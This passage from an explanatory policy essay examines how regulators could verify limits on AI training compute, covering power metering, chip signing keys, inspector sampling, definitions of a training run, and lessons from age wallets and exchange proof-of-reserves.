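Hidden chips need electricity, whereas an exchange can hide an account by deleting a row in a table. A site with 10,000 chips is about large enough for satellites to find. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of about 5,000 chips, each harder to find, could work together on one large run.

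If all 30,000 chips are in one building, a regulator could put a meter on its power supply. Kimpson and colleagues studied how much hidden work such a meter could rule out. But the same number of operations can take different amounts of energy. If the declared work could use anywhere from 80 to 100 units of energy, a reading of 100 might mean that the declared work used all 100, or that it used 80 and hidden work used the other 20.

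They express the hidden work as a share of what the machines could do at full speed. Our operator's hidden 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP is about 13% of what 30,000 chips could do in 145 days. Measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, gave these results:

| What the regulator has | Hidden work it cannot rule out, as a share of full capacity |
|---|---|
| Power readings only | Up to 116% |
| Power readings and the strictest additional checks | Up to 5.9% |

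(The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster.)

If these results held for our operator's chips, the meter alone would not detect the violation, but the strictest checks, which include repeating some of the declared work, would. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which the regulator would have to confirm separately.

A meter is better at showing that training is happening. The chips in a training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a method that finds this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of runs when the operator did not try to hide them. With the strongest evasion they tried, 13% of runs went undetected for a day, but in a small experiment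 that evasion increased the compute needed for training by 93%.

This method would help if our operator claimed that the 10,000 chips were only answering users' questions. It wouldn't show how large the training run was, and other work with a regular rhythm could set off a false alarm. The evidence comes from simulated data centres, so the method still needs a test in a real one.

### Can a chip maker play the part of the state?

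For compute, the nearest equivalent of the state registry that signs a birth date is the chip maker, which puts a signing key in each chip.

The chip maker's position is weaker than the registry's. The registry knows the birth date when it signs the licence, and the date never changes. The chip maker can vouch at the factory only for the chip's identity. The chip counts computation later, in a building the operator controls, so the regulator also has to trust the counter. The chip maker also earns money from the operator, while a registry gains nothing by recording a 15-year-old as 18.

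Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security, so he relies on inspectors seeing the damage that most such attacks leave. They would examine a random sample of chips. He estimates that about 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide, with a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its completion. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had 280 inspectors in 2021. By his formula, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would need about a tenth as many inspectors, because a larger run leaves traces on more chips.

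The comparison with a registry fails if the suspect is a government. A government might order a chip maker in its own country to supply chips that undercount, whereas teenagers can't order a registry to change their birth dates. Shavit recommends publishing the design of the chip's security components so that other countries can look for hidden weaknesses. Those countries would then have to confirm that the chips in the building match the published design.

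People can also evade a rule when every signed statement is true. An adult can lend a child a genuine proof of age, and several operators can contribute chips to one training run while each truthfully reports a total below the limit. Shavit proposes monitoring all operators as if they were one. This requires much more sampling, and in a treaty it requires governments to agree on a shared inspectorate.

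### What counts as one training run?

Even a complete list of chips doesn't settle whether the operator broke the law. Suppose it reports all 30,000 and says it used them as follows:

- 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP to train the final model
- 0.2 × 10^26 on trial versions that it abandoned
- 0.4 × 10^26 to have an older model write practice material for the new one

If the law counts only the first item, the operator is below the limit. If it also counts the practice material, the total is 1.3 × 10^26, and adding the trial versions brings it to 1.5 × 10^26. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm any of these totals, but lawmakers have to choose which one the limit applies to.

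People can disagree about how to calculate a reserve ratio. Binance's ratio in the Mazars report, for example, depended on whether customers' loans were subtracted. Age checks avoid this problem because everyone agrees on how to calculate age.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides AI companies' compute into several stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal use and public use. According to the paper, companies are likely to track their total compute closely, and the main difficulty is sorting it into categories. Someone would have to check the labels, because an operator near the limit has an incentive to call training "evaluation".

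A limit on everything an operator's chips do would make the labels unnecessary. But it would penalise a company for having many users, which has little to do with how powerful its models are.

### The argument from wallets

Age wallets give advocates of compute proofs a good reason for optimism. Google's proof works with the licences that states already issue, and the European Commission then included it in its specification. Many AI chips already have signing keys, and cloud companies already measure usage to calculate their bills. A regulator could start with these keys and measurements without waiting for a practical proof of training.

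Privacy could also make stricter checks acceptable. An operator that would refuse to hand over its logs might agree to prove its total compute use, and so might a government that doesn't want a rival to know how it uses its chips.

The strongest part of this argument is that a rule can make it pointless to leave chips out, just as it is pointless to show nothing at an age check and be refused entry. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would stop working without a current licence or a regular software update, perhaps every three months. If a chip had to submit its count to renew the licence, our operator would have to report the 10,000 missing chips or lose the use of them, and the regulator would no longer depend on someone noticing that they were missing.

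But this requires hardware that most existing chips lack, and that hardware must withstand attack by governments. Google could also build on an established standard for mobile driving licences. In 2025, Balan and colleagues found no common standard for distributing zero-knowledge proofs outside particular systems such as blockchains. Even with these advantages, the EU's age app was still a pilot in November 2026.

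### The argument from exchanges

Exchanges show how easily people mistake a narrow proof for broad assurance. Our operator has proved that 20,000 listed chips performed 10^26 operations. A newspaper would probably report that the company had proved it obeyed the law. A minister who read this might see no reason to pay for inspectors, and the proof would then make the violation harder to discover.

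"Proof of training" sounds as if it covers everything, much as "proof of reserves" did, and more sophisticated cryptography wouldn't prevent this misunderstanding. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs of every training step from proofs of a single property, such as the test score that Liang and colleagues prove. Both kinds can be correct and useful, but neither kind accounts for chips that the operator left out.

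Regulators could make the same mistake as an exchange's customers, even though they are professionals. US audit officials recognised the limits of reserve reports within months of the FTX collapse, but nuclear inspectors have relied too much on a narrow check. Avellar and Grunewald write that the IAEA's early focus on routine inspections of facilities contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began using a wider range of information about each country.

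A mistake could also be harder to repair. Binance could replace the coins it lost, but a regulator can't untrain a model, and Shavit notes that people could copy its weights undetected. A fine after day 145 would punish the operator but wouldn't remove the model.

The argument from exchanges fits our example better, because the operator writes its own list of chips. The wallet argument becomes convincing only if someone else keeps the list, or if unlisted chips can't run. A regulator should therefore set up a chip register before it accepts a proof of total compute. With a reliable register, the regulator would very probably have caught this operator by asking to see 12 randomly chosen chips, even without a zero-knowledge proof.
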